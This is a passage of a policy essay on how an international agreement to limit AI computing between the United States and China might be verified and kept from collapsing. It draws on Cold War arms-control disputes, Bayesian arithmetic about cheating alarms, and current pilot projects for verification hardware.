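A deal between only two countries would also remove the protection China relied on in the CTBT, a council vote on whether to inspect. Either the accuser or the accused would have to decide instead. China might therefore want a wider organisation, perhaps one based on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that it has launched in Shanghai.

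China would probably also object to any limit that froze the present balance. The United States has about six times as many nuclear warheads in its military stockpile as China and, by the estimates given earlier, about five times as much AI computing power. Under an equal ceiling of 5 million H100 equivalents each, the United States would have to switch off about 65% of its chips, while China could add almost 80% to its own. Fu Cong's 2020 answer suggests China would be glad to sign such a deal, but the United States would be as unlikely to offer it as it was to cut its warheads to China's level.

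AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could make China more flexible. China's leading AI developers are commercial companies, and some publish their models for anyone to download, so inspections would often be more like checking a chemical plant or an audit file than a missile base. These companies care about foreign markets, which gives other countries the kind of leverage that worked in 2022. A loss of control over AI would also threaten China's own government, whereas a nuclear test ban mainly restrained its weapons designers.

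Two other differences make China less likely to accept inspection. First, inspecting a commercial data centre could expose military work. Second, China isn't yet ready to stop, as it was in July 1996 when it had finished its nuclear tests. It is still building the chip industry that American export controls have forced it to develop, and a cap would hold China back least after that industry has caught up. If the test-ban talks are a guide, Chinese negotiators might raise objections to inspection, some of them sincere, until then.

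## How ambiguous evidence of cheating breaks agreements

If the United States and China agreed on limits and inspections, sooner or later one of them would see something it couldn't explain, such as a data centre drawing far more power than its owner had declared. That would be a reason to wonder whether the other country was cheating, but not proof that it was.

Past disputes have tended to follow the same path. Monitoring picks up a signal, and analysts list possible explanations, some of them innocent. Their government asks the other side about it in private. If the answer doesn't satisfy officials, or if someone leaks the story, the charge becomes public and neither side can back down easily. The accuser then demands access, which the accused may refuse because it is guilty or because it has other secrets to protect. Finally, the accuser responds with anything from a protest to leaving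 the agreement.

### Why the same alarm divides people

Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm 60% of the time when a state is cheating and 5% of the time when it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance of cheating after an alarm. If p is the chance someone put on cheating beforehand, it is

(p × 0.60) / (p × 0.60 + (1 − p) × 0.05).

An official who began with a 5% estimate that the rival was cheating should raise it to 0.03 / 0.0775, or about 39%, after the alarm. A colleague who began at 30% should rise to 0.18 / 0.215, or about 84%. Both reasoned correctly from the same alarm, but the first now thinks the rival is probably honest and the second thinks it is very likely cheating.

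| Suspicion beforehand | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After a check with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 59% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 39% | 88% | 2% |
| 30% | 84% | 98% | 15% |
| 50% | 92% | 99% | 30% |

More evidence brings people closer to agreement if it is independent. Two reports that trace back to one informant count as one piece of evidence, and officials who don't know the reports share a source will become too confident.

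People also disagree about how often honest behaviour sets off the alarm. If the true figure is 30% instead of 5%, the two officials end up putting the chance of cheating at 10% and 46%. The right figure may be unknown for a new monitoring method.

### How sure a government has to be

A government may leave a deal even if it thinks its rival is probably honest. Under the illustrative payoffs used earlier, staying is worth 100 if the rival is honest and −100 if it is cheating undetected. Leaving is worth 40 if the rival was honest, because the race resumes, and 30 if it was cheating. Leaving is better once the probability of cheating passes about 32%, so the official at 39% should favour leaving. If missed cheating is worth −1,000, the threshold drops to 5.5%, and almost any alarm would end the deal.

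A quick inspection can be better than either leaving the agreement or ignoring the alarm. Suppose it would settle whether the other side is cheating, but the delay subtracts 5 points. For the official who puts the chance of cheating at 39%, inspecting is worth 68 points, leaving 36 and ignoring the alarm 23. For the official who puts it at 84%, inspecting is still slightly better than leaving, at 36 points against 32. But if the delay subtracts 20 points, because a forbidden training run may be nearly finished, the more suspicious official would do better to leave at once.

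The accused state may refuse the inspection. Suppose cheaters refuse 90% of the time and honest states refuse 50% of the time to protect unrelated secrets. A refusal would raise the probability that the state is cheating from 39% to only 53%. If the agreement protected those secrets well enough that honest states refused only 5% of the time, a refusal would raise the probability to 92%. Protecting an inspected state's secrets therefore also makes a refusal stronger evidence of cheating.

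### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A large radar deep inside the country could help run a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. In 1983 American satellites photographed such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, facing north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

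The Americans were right that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, but the more alarming interpretation, that it was preparation for a nationwide defence, was wrong. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) published a note from December 1986 in which Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, told his superiors that the radar contradicted the treaty. Six months earlier, an internal CIA report had concluded that the radar would close a gap in early warning, and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. That report stayed secret until 2000, and in public the United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) warned that this and other Soviet activities might be preparations for a nationwide defence.

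In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to take members of Congress to the site, where the group took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year. Secretary of State George Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantling, and five senior Soviet officials advised holding out for something in return.

By August 1988 the Americans had been complaining about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk for over five years, both in the ABM treaty's private commission and elsewhere. They now said they would sign no new agreement on long-range weapons while the radar stood, and that they might declare it a "material breach". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, that declaration would have given them legal grounds to leave the treaty. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles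 Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face". American officials understood this, and the State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggested letting the Soviets salvage part of their investment and pairing the dismantling with a joint statement on the treaty.

In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation". The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that he defended the decision to dismantle it as a way to save the treaty and make possible an agreement on long-range weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States signed that agreement, START, in 1991. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences, without accusing anyone of cheating.

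The treaty survived partly because the violation proceeded slowly. The radar was still unfinished after six years, so the United States could wait without losing anything, and its satellites could confirm the dismantling. The United States also wanted the START treaty. Some officials had less interest in a settlement because the radar had helped the Reagan administration argue for its missile defence programme, as The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* pointed out.

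### Yellow rain

In a speech in Berlin on 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its allies for use in Southeast Asia (Tucker, 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*). Refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill, and an American laboratory had found the toxins on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

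Later investigation discredited the evidence. British and US Army laboratories did not find the toxins in their own samples. The yellow spots consisted largely of pollen, and scientists who went to Thailand in 1984 watched swarms of wild honeybees produce showers of similar yellow droppings. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) report in *Yellow Rain* that in 1984 the administration nevertheless included the charge in its first report to Congress on Soviet violations and was still repeating it three years later.

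The convention survived, though it had no inspectors who could have settled the matter. UN investigators went to Thailand but couldn't enter Laos or Cambodia, and reached no firm conclusion.

American officials were right to suspect the Soviet Union, which was running a huge secret biological weapons programme at the time, but the evidence they cited was bad. Someone who already puts the chance of cheating at 70% needs only a weak sign to become nearly certain, and has little reason to ask how often honest behaviour would produce the same sign. In this case, the question was what else leaves yellow spots on leaves. The mistake probably made it easier for sceptics to dismiss better-founded charges.

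### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor and plants at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium for bombs, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and arranged for a group of countries to build two power reactors.

The United States and North Korea resolved one suspicion peacefully. In 1998 American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might be building a secret reactor in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit. In May 1999, around the time the United States pledged a large amount of food aid, North Korea let in an American team, which found the tunnels empty.

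In 2002 the agencies concluded that North Korea was buying equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The framework did not mention enrichment directly, but it committed North Korea to take steps towards carrying out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. An American envoy, James Kelly, raised the matter in Pyongyang in October. His delegation believed North Korean officials had admitted to the programme, but North Korea later denied that they had.

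The United States and its partners stopped fuel oil shipments to North Korea from December 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that month and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then extracted enough plutonium for several bombs from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that had been under seal for eight years, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The charge was broadly true, though American agencies may have overestimated the programme's progress. In 2002 the CIA thought an enrichment plant might be fully working by the middle of the decade. In 2007 an intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that North Korea was trying to enrich uranium on a large scale. North Korea removed most of the doubt in 2010, when it showed visiting American scientists a plant it said had 2,000 centrifuges.

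The response harmed the United States more than the violation had. The uranium programme was years from producing a bomb, but the plutonium was ready to use, and the collapse of the deal released it. A narrower penalty, such as delaying the power reactors, might have preserved the freeze, which was working.

Some officials didn't want to preserve the agreement. John Bolton, then the senior State Department official for arms control, later wrote in *Surrender Is Not an Option* (2007) that the intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework".

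### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so neither side had inspectors in place when the next dispute began.

The United States first complained privately in 2013 that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. It made the charge public in July 2014 but kept most of the evidence secret, and for years it did not name the missile. The treaty's private commission did not meet to discuss the charge until November 2016. In 2017 American officials said Russia had begun to deploy the missile, which they identified as the 9M729.

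The treaty allowed longer-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then at shorter distances from a mobile one. Together, he said, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile of forbidden range.

Russia said the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the launcher and the missile's container near Moscow. American officials stayed away, because nobody can tell a missile's range from its container. Russia made its own accusations, including that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

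NATO governments backed the American finding, and a violation is by far the most likely reading of the public evidence. It is less clear that the violation ended the treaty. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno 2026), the US undersecretary of state for arms control said that Trump left because Russian violations had created an "intolerable disadvantage". But the United States had stayed in the treaty for five years after its first complaint. By 2018 Russia had deployed the missile, and American officials had also become more worried about China, which could build as many missiles of this kind as it liked. Trump mentioned China when he announced the decision. Bolton, by then his national security adviser, had co-written a 2011 article calling for the treaty to be widened or abandoned, two years before the United States first accused Russia of violating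 it.

### Evidence as a cause and as an excuse

| Case | What people saw | The charge | What proved true | What happened to the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk, 1983–89 | A radar in the wrong place | A violation, perhaps part of a nationwide defence | The violation, but not the defence | It survived until 2002 |
| Yellow rain, from 1981 | Refugees' accounts, toxins on a leaf | Soviet toxin warfare | Probably nothing | It survived |
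| North Korea, 2002 | Purchases of enrichment equipment | A secret route to a bomb | A programme of uncertain size | It collapsed within months |
| INF Treaty, 2013–19 | Missile tests | A banned missile | Very probably the charge | The United States left |

The accuser's willingness to stay in an agreement if the accused fixed the problem is a better guide to whether it survived than the strength of the evidence. The United States had photographs of the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it stayed in the ABM Treaty, named a remedy, got it, and went on to sign START. Its evidence on North Korean enrichment was weaker, yet the Agreed Framework collapsed within months.

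Evidence of enrichment did real damage to the Agreed Framework because even supporters of the deal found it hard to defend oil shipments to North Korea while it was building a second way to make a bomb. The evidence also gave opponents a chance to end the deal. In the INF case, the United States called on Russia to destroy every 9M729 missile as a remedy. Russia refused, so nobody knows whether Trump would have stayed in the treaty if Russia had agreed, given that China remained outside it.

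### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used cavity decoupling to muffle the seismic signal and had been preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the network used to detect such explosions. In a statement that day, the CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

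Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, gave details of the signal, which a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away had recorded at magnitude 2.75. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion. The same day the CTBTO confirmed that it had recorded two very small events at 09:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne level, so the CTBTO could not judge their cause with confidence.

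NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, studied the signal independently. It found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, which is typical of explosions. But earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in recordings from only one good station. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Satellite images didn't settle the question either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

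Decoupling makes the explosion's size hard to judge. American officials later spoke of a 10-ton explosion. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which estimated that a cavity in hard rock like that at China's test site could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. If 10 tons is the apparent size, the true size could have been 200 to 400 tons. If 10 tons already allows for decoupling, the explosion was tiny, and China would have learned much less from it.

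The strength of the evidence also depends on how the Americans found the signal. Suppose China's test region has 100 tiny earthquakes a year and 2% of them look like explosions at a single station. Analysts who searched the records would find two suspicious events a year even if China never tested. If an informant or an intercepted message had already pointed to 22 June, a suspicious signal on that date would be far stronger evidence. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the government had any such intelligence.

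Both governments claimed more than the seismic data support. China's ambassador in Vienna cited the CTBTO's first statement to reject the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but the CTBTO's network can miss explosions below 500 tonnes, so it can't rule out a small one. DiNanno made the charge while explaining Trump's order to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and China called the charge a pretext. The charge may still be true, but the United States could use it to justify resuming tests.

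Nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty takes effect, so the two governments have talked instead. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports quiet discussions about the allegation and about visits to each other's sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), a source familiar with the matter told CNN that China had raised the idea first. Senior Chinese officials denied it to the Arms Control Association. In October, the US mission to the UN called the test ban an "unverifiable treaty".

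### What keeps a suspicion from ending a deal

A standing private commission lets a government ask about suspicious activity without accusing anyone in public. The American and Soviet commission worked well in the 1970s, when the Soviets could show that some puzzling silos were launch-control posts. It could not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar while the Soviet side was lying, but it let the two countries argue for years without ending the treaty. A commission has to meet promptly to be much use, and the INF commission first took up the Russian missile more than two years after the charge became public.

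Governments can also agree in advance on what counts as a violation and how to measure it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but arguments over Soviet cheating stalled it in the Senate, as Michael Krepon recalls in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. Much of the trouble came from the different geology of the two countries' test sites. By the formulas given earlier, a Soviet explosion of exactly 150 kilotons would have had a magnitude of about 6.1, which in Nevada would have meant roughly 470 kilotons. American analysts corrected for the difference, but for years their correction was too small.

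In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, using a cable buried near the bomb. They then agreed on new verification rules, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect in 1990. Measuring what compliance looks like before anyone makes an accusation does more to settle arguments about cheating than a better detector would. American scientists still take such measurements, and in September 2026 they set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

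A right to demand **challenge inspections** would replace bargaining like that before the Kumchang-ri visit. This right matters most when evidence fades quickly. An inspector who visited China's nuclear test site now could learn something about its tunnels but probably couldn't settle what happened in 2020. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, proposes that the nuclear powers consult each other and build confidence about activities at their former test sites, as a step towards clarifying allegations.

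**Graded responses** let a government act on moderate suspicion. If it can only do nothing or leave, then by the earlier arithmetic it should leave at 32%. If it can also tighten inspections or withhold a benefit, it can apply pressure while keeping the parts of the agreement that still work. The United States applied such pressure over Krasnoyarsk by refusing to conclude START. In a reassessment of Iklé's essay on what follows detection, Roberts (2001) found that governments had developed substantial political, military and economic tools for dealing with violators. He also saw the major powers' ability to enforce treaties as increasingly essential to their special status at the UN. That ability offers little assurance when the suspect is itself a major power with a veto.

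Someone also has to decide whether the evidence shows cheating. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains that the United States has the satellites and analysts to judge for itself, while many countries rely on international organisations. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would surely each insist on judging for themselves. An international body could still publish how often each kind of alarm is false, which would remove one reason for them to disagree.

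### An unexplained power load

Suppose China has declared a data centre with 40,000 H100s that only serves customers. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, it should draw 56 megawatts. American analysts estimate from its cooling equipment that it has been drawing 75 for three weeks. The extra 19 megawatts could power about 13,600 undeclared chips. It could also have an innocent cause:

| Innocent explanation | What would support it |
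|---|---|
| Hot weather has made cooling less efficient | The load rises and falls with the temperature |
| The analysts' estimate is wrong | A meter on the building's supply |
| The owner is testing new power or cooling equipment | Maintenance records, a load that soon ends |
| The owner has installed permitted chips that use more power | Purchase records and a count |
| Another tenant is running weather simulations or mining cryptocurrency | Contracts and a visit |
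| The site does military work that the deal allows | Perhaps only a visit with the screens covered |

The last explanation is the most dangerous, because an honest host would have a good reason not to give it.

A hypothetical training run that takes 12 weeks on 40,000 chips would take about 35 weeks on 13,600 chips alone, which would leave time to question the host. If the host had also diverted its declared chips, the run would take only about nine weeks, and three have already passed. The deal therefore needs deadlines. The host might have three days to answer a private query and a week to let inspectors attach a meter, and inspectors might visit to count the chips by the end of the second week. Meanwhile, the host could switch off the disputed equipment. Gorbachev offered a similar pause when he proposed to stop building the Krasnoyarsk radar, although the United States wanted it dismantled.

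The two officials now put the chance of cheating at 39% and 84%. China then shows that the load followed the temperature. If an honest host could show this half the time and a cheater 10% of the time, the officials' estimates drop to 11% and 51%. Inspectors then count the chips and find none missing or extra, a result they would get 99% of the time at an honest site and 5% of the time at a dishonest one. The estimates fall to 0.6% and 4.9%, both below the 5.5% at which a government that considered missed cheating disastrous would leave the agreement. Without the visit, the more suspicious official would still have thought cheating slightly more likely than not.

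Queries would have to be routine. If a deal covered 560 sites and each produced one innocent oddity every two years, the commission would receive more than five a week. Answering queries every week would be a nuisance, but a government used to doing so is less likely to treat one as an insult. The answers would also gradually show both sides how often compliant sites look suspicious.

An unexpectedly capable model would be harder to deal with. Its developer might have found a better training method, trained it on a rival model's answers, let it think for longer, or finished training before the deal began. When DeepSeek released R1, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips it couldn't talk about, while others credited clever engineering. Inspectors can't settle that kind of dispute afterwards with a power meter.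 They would need training records that the developer could not have rewritten, and by then the model would already exist.

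## Building verification tools before there is a deal to verify

A developer's training records can settle a dispute only if someone installed tamper-proof equipment before the training began. Other checks also need long preparation. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that would require states to install special verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had checked. After a frightening accident, governments might want a deal within months. Supporters of early research therefore want to develop the tools now, although neither Washington nor Beijing is asking for limits. Both governments could later choose whether to use them.

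### What the option is worth

On this argument, a government should pay for the tools if

(chance that governments seek a deal) × (added chance that the deal succeeds) × (its value over racing) > cost.

Suppose the two governments have a 20% chance of seeking a deal, the tools raise a deal's chance of success by 30 percentage points, and success is worth $1 trillion more than racing. The tools are then worth 0.2 × 0.3 × $1 trillion, or $60 billion. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

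| Chance that governments seek a deal | Added chance of success | Value over racing | Most that the tools are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 points | $1 trillion | $60 billion |
| 5% | 30 points | $1 trillion | $15 billion |
| 20% | 3 points | $1 trillion | $6 billion |
| 20% | 30 points | $100 billion | $6 billion |
| 5% | 3 points | $100 billion | $150 million |

Halving any input halves the answer, so the most uncertain inputs matter most, and the value of a deal is the most uncertain of all. World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so a deal that cut the chance of a disaster costing a full year's output by one percentage point would be worth about $1 trillion. People who fear human extinction would put the value much higher. A government that expects to win the race might put it below zero, but then it would not seek a deal and would lose only what it had spent on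 research.

The added chance of success needs the most scrutiny because it could be zero. Under the earlier illustrative payoffs, a government that expects its rival to cheat half the time needs a 62% chance of timely detection. Tools that raise detection from 40% to 60% would not change its decision unless they were improved slightly more, enough to reach 62%.

Tools also have to be ready in time. Suppose governments are equally likely to start seeking a deal at any point in the next five years, the tools take three years to build, and negotiators can wait six months for them. If work starts today, there is a 50% chance that the tools will be ready in time. If it starts a year from now, the chance falls to 30%. With the first row's inputs, that delay would reduce the tools' value from $30 billion to $18 billion.

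Better tools might also make governments more willing to seek a deal. Harack and colleagues argue that research now can reduce the cost of later agreements and the security worries about them. Better tools could also make a deal more valuable by allowing narrower limits. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (6 August 2026) that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. With better tools, they could restrict the most dangerous work and let the rest continue.

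### What earlier research programmes achieved

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) started Project Vela in 1959, after new data from Nevada undermined the monitoring network that experts had agreed on the previous year. Vela began four years before the 1963 test ban, although the Institute for Progress, the think tank that published the August report, describes it as a project to verify that treaty. The earlier start makes Vela a better precedent for the institute's proposals.

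One branch of Vela paid for research on underground explosions. It equipped about 120 stations in some 60 countries with standardized seismographs, so scientists could compare earthquake records from around the world. The records also helped confirm the theory of plate tectonics. By the late 1960s, seismologists could reliably tell most explosions from earthquakes.

Another branch built satellites to detect nuclear explosions in space and, later, in the atmosphere. The first pair went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect. In 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, over the southern ocean. American experts disagreed about whether it was a test, and the government has never publicly settled the question.

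Vela solved much of the technical problem, but governments didn't agree on a complete ban until 1996. In the formula's terms, research had raised the chance that a deal would succeed, but for most of that time at least one superpower didn't want a deal.

The **Group of Scientific Experts** spent two decades preparing for a nuclear test ban treaty that might never have been agreed. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, to design an international exchange of seismic data. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. They were told to design the system but not to judge whether it could adequately verify a test ban. This limit probably helped the group survive after 1982, when the Reagan administration decided not to resume talks on a complete ban.

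The group tested its ideas in three large trials. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged seismic measurements over the network that weather services used. In 1991 they sent fuller recordings to data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The four centres had trouble producing a consistent list of events, so the group redesigned the system around a single centre. The third trial began in January 1995, during the treaty negotiations, and supplied the model for the treaty's 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. Diplomats still argued over inspections, but they did not have to design a seismic network.

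The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which helped settle how to check the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, was much quicker. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to try out measurements at each other's test sites. Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The shock wave from each bomb crushed a buried cable, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the 1974 treaty that set the limit took effect that December.

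They could move within nine months partly because American laboratories had already used the cable method at home for years. Private scientists had helped too. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Soviet test site. The experiment supports building tools early, but its designers, unlike AI engineers, knew from a signed treaty what they had to measure.

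### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They wrote that industry, government and society might need "the option to buy time" as AI takes over more AI research, according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for creating that option.

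The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of these 1,134, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Published counts differ because the total grew over the following weeks. The named signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

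The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that those he had spoken to wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, and did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The voluntary accord that Trump reached with technology companies two months later includes independent audits. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports that he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Auditors could gain useful experience under this accord, but it is domestic, and the signatories had asked for an international effort.

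### What the Institute for Progress wants to build

The institute's report turns the request into 23 recommendations, six of them about verification. The central one is to create a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models. The consortium would fund engineers, decide which claims inspectors need to check, and make sure the tools are ready in time.

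Hardware is a major bottleneck. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The institute wants companies to donate equipment that outside researchers could use and even break. It also proposes a pilot data centre with all the checks installed, research programmes at two federal science agencies, and better intelligence on where foreign countries keep their chips. Separately, it wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year for all its work.

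Small prizes would reward clearly defined advances, such as more efficient cryptographic proofs. An earlier industry competition paid out more than $4 million for faster proofs and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category. The institute also proposes a larger contest in which each team gets a small cluster and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win money by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated. The institute concedes that no competition could match the attacks a major power would attempt.

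These projects would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. That is more than the tools are worth in the table's most pessimistic row, but far less than they are worth in any other. Installing new hardware everywhere by replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion by the earlier estimate, twice what the tools are worth in the first row. The option argument therefore supports research and pilots much more strongly than it supports immediate installation.

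Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the statement, thinks the recommendations would give countries "more moves they can make on the gameboard". In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) mentions moving computing power and staff from developing new models to spreading the use of existing ones or making automated research safer. The institute means something similar by "pacing", and under its version AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

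### The pilots so far

The Institute for Progress reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. A workshop in May attracted more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), but its scope was broader, covering all the ways that outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

Amodo, which is building a pilot on one rack of H200 chips, has published a discouraging estimate that wiping a server tray could take over 24 hours. The estimate rests partly on a test of a disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second. The disk slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged only about 160 megabytes a second over a terabyte. samdorey corrected an earlier version of the analysis, which had left out part of a security requirement. Publishing such errors is useful because the field has so few people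 to check each other's work.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, has set up a more adversarial test with 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to check where the chips are, what work they are doing and which model is loaded. The institute's own specialists will try to defeat the verification equipment by faking power readings, sending data through hidden channels and tampering with the hardware. Lucid won't see their test plan in advance, and the results will be published even if the attacks succeed.

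One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. That would be a respectable result for an experiment, but 10% of a country's chips could be enough for a very large training run. Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

Lucid also reports that Amodo, assessing the whole field, found good progress on the basic algorithms but judged that work on securing the computers that rerun declared jobs, installing network taps safely and organising physical audits was not on track. Nobody had begun attacking a complete recomputation system. The missing work is mostly ordinary engineering and security testing, which money and access to hardware could speed up.

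Access is improving slowly. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free use of a site in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish their results. The site has one cabinet and no guaranteed AI chips.

The most complete published demonstration of such tools tested a model's safety rather than compliance with a limit on its training. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google the questions. Both sides approved the software before the encrypted questions and weights entered a protected area of Google's computers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions. These tests show that the method works between cooperating organisations, but a hostile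 government would need much stronger assurances because Google owned the computers.

Governments have funded some related work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending nearly £50 million on a programme to help AI agents negotiate and verify things with one another, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. Some of the programme's research on cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware might also help to check an agreement between states, though that is not its purpose.

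### How expected advances change today's choice

A government that expects better tools might postpone a deal. Under the earlier payoffs, if the rival is equally likely to cheat or comply, a deal is worth 65 times the chance of detection, and racing is worth 40. A deal with 50% detection is worth 32.5, so the government would race. If the government expects 80% detection in three years, a deal would be worth 52 then, and the government could reasonably plan to race now and sign later.

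Three years of racing could change that calculation. If those years carried a 2% chance of a catastrophe valued at −1,000, and the weaker deal would have avoided that risk, signing now would be slightly better than waiting. Governments that expect a limit on an activity also have a reason to do as much of it as possible before the limit takes effect. The United States hurried through a series of nuclear tests just before the 1958 moratorium, and China tested six times during the negotiations on the 1996 test ban. AI developers could likewise rush to buy chips before a cap.

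Putting off the research itself is harder to justify, even though AI may soon do much of the engineering and make the work cheaper and faster. In the earlier example, a government that waited a year would need AI to shorten a three-year project to two just to finish on the same date. If it started now, it could still use better AI as it arrives.

**A weaker deal now, with stronger checks later,** has a precedent in the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Both superpowers said they would respect it from 1976, fourteen years before the better verification rules took effect. An AI deal could begin with a register of large data centres and a physical count of chips, then add power probes and network taps once both sides had tested them. Meanwhile, inspectors would learn what compliant sites look like. One side could accept the easy terms and then stall, so the deal might need to expire unless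 the stronger checks were working by an agreed date.

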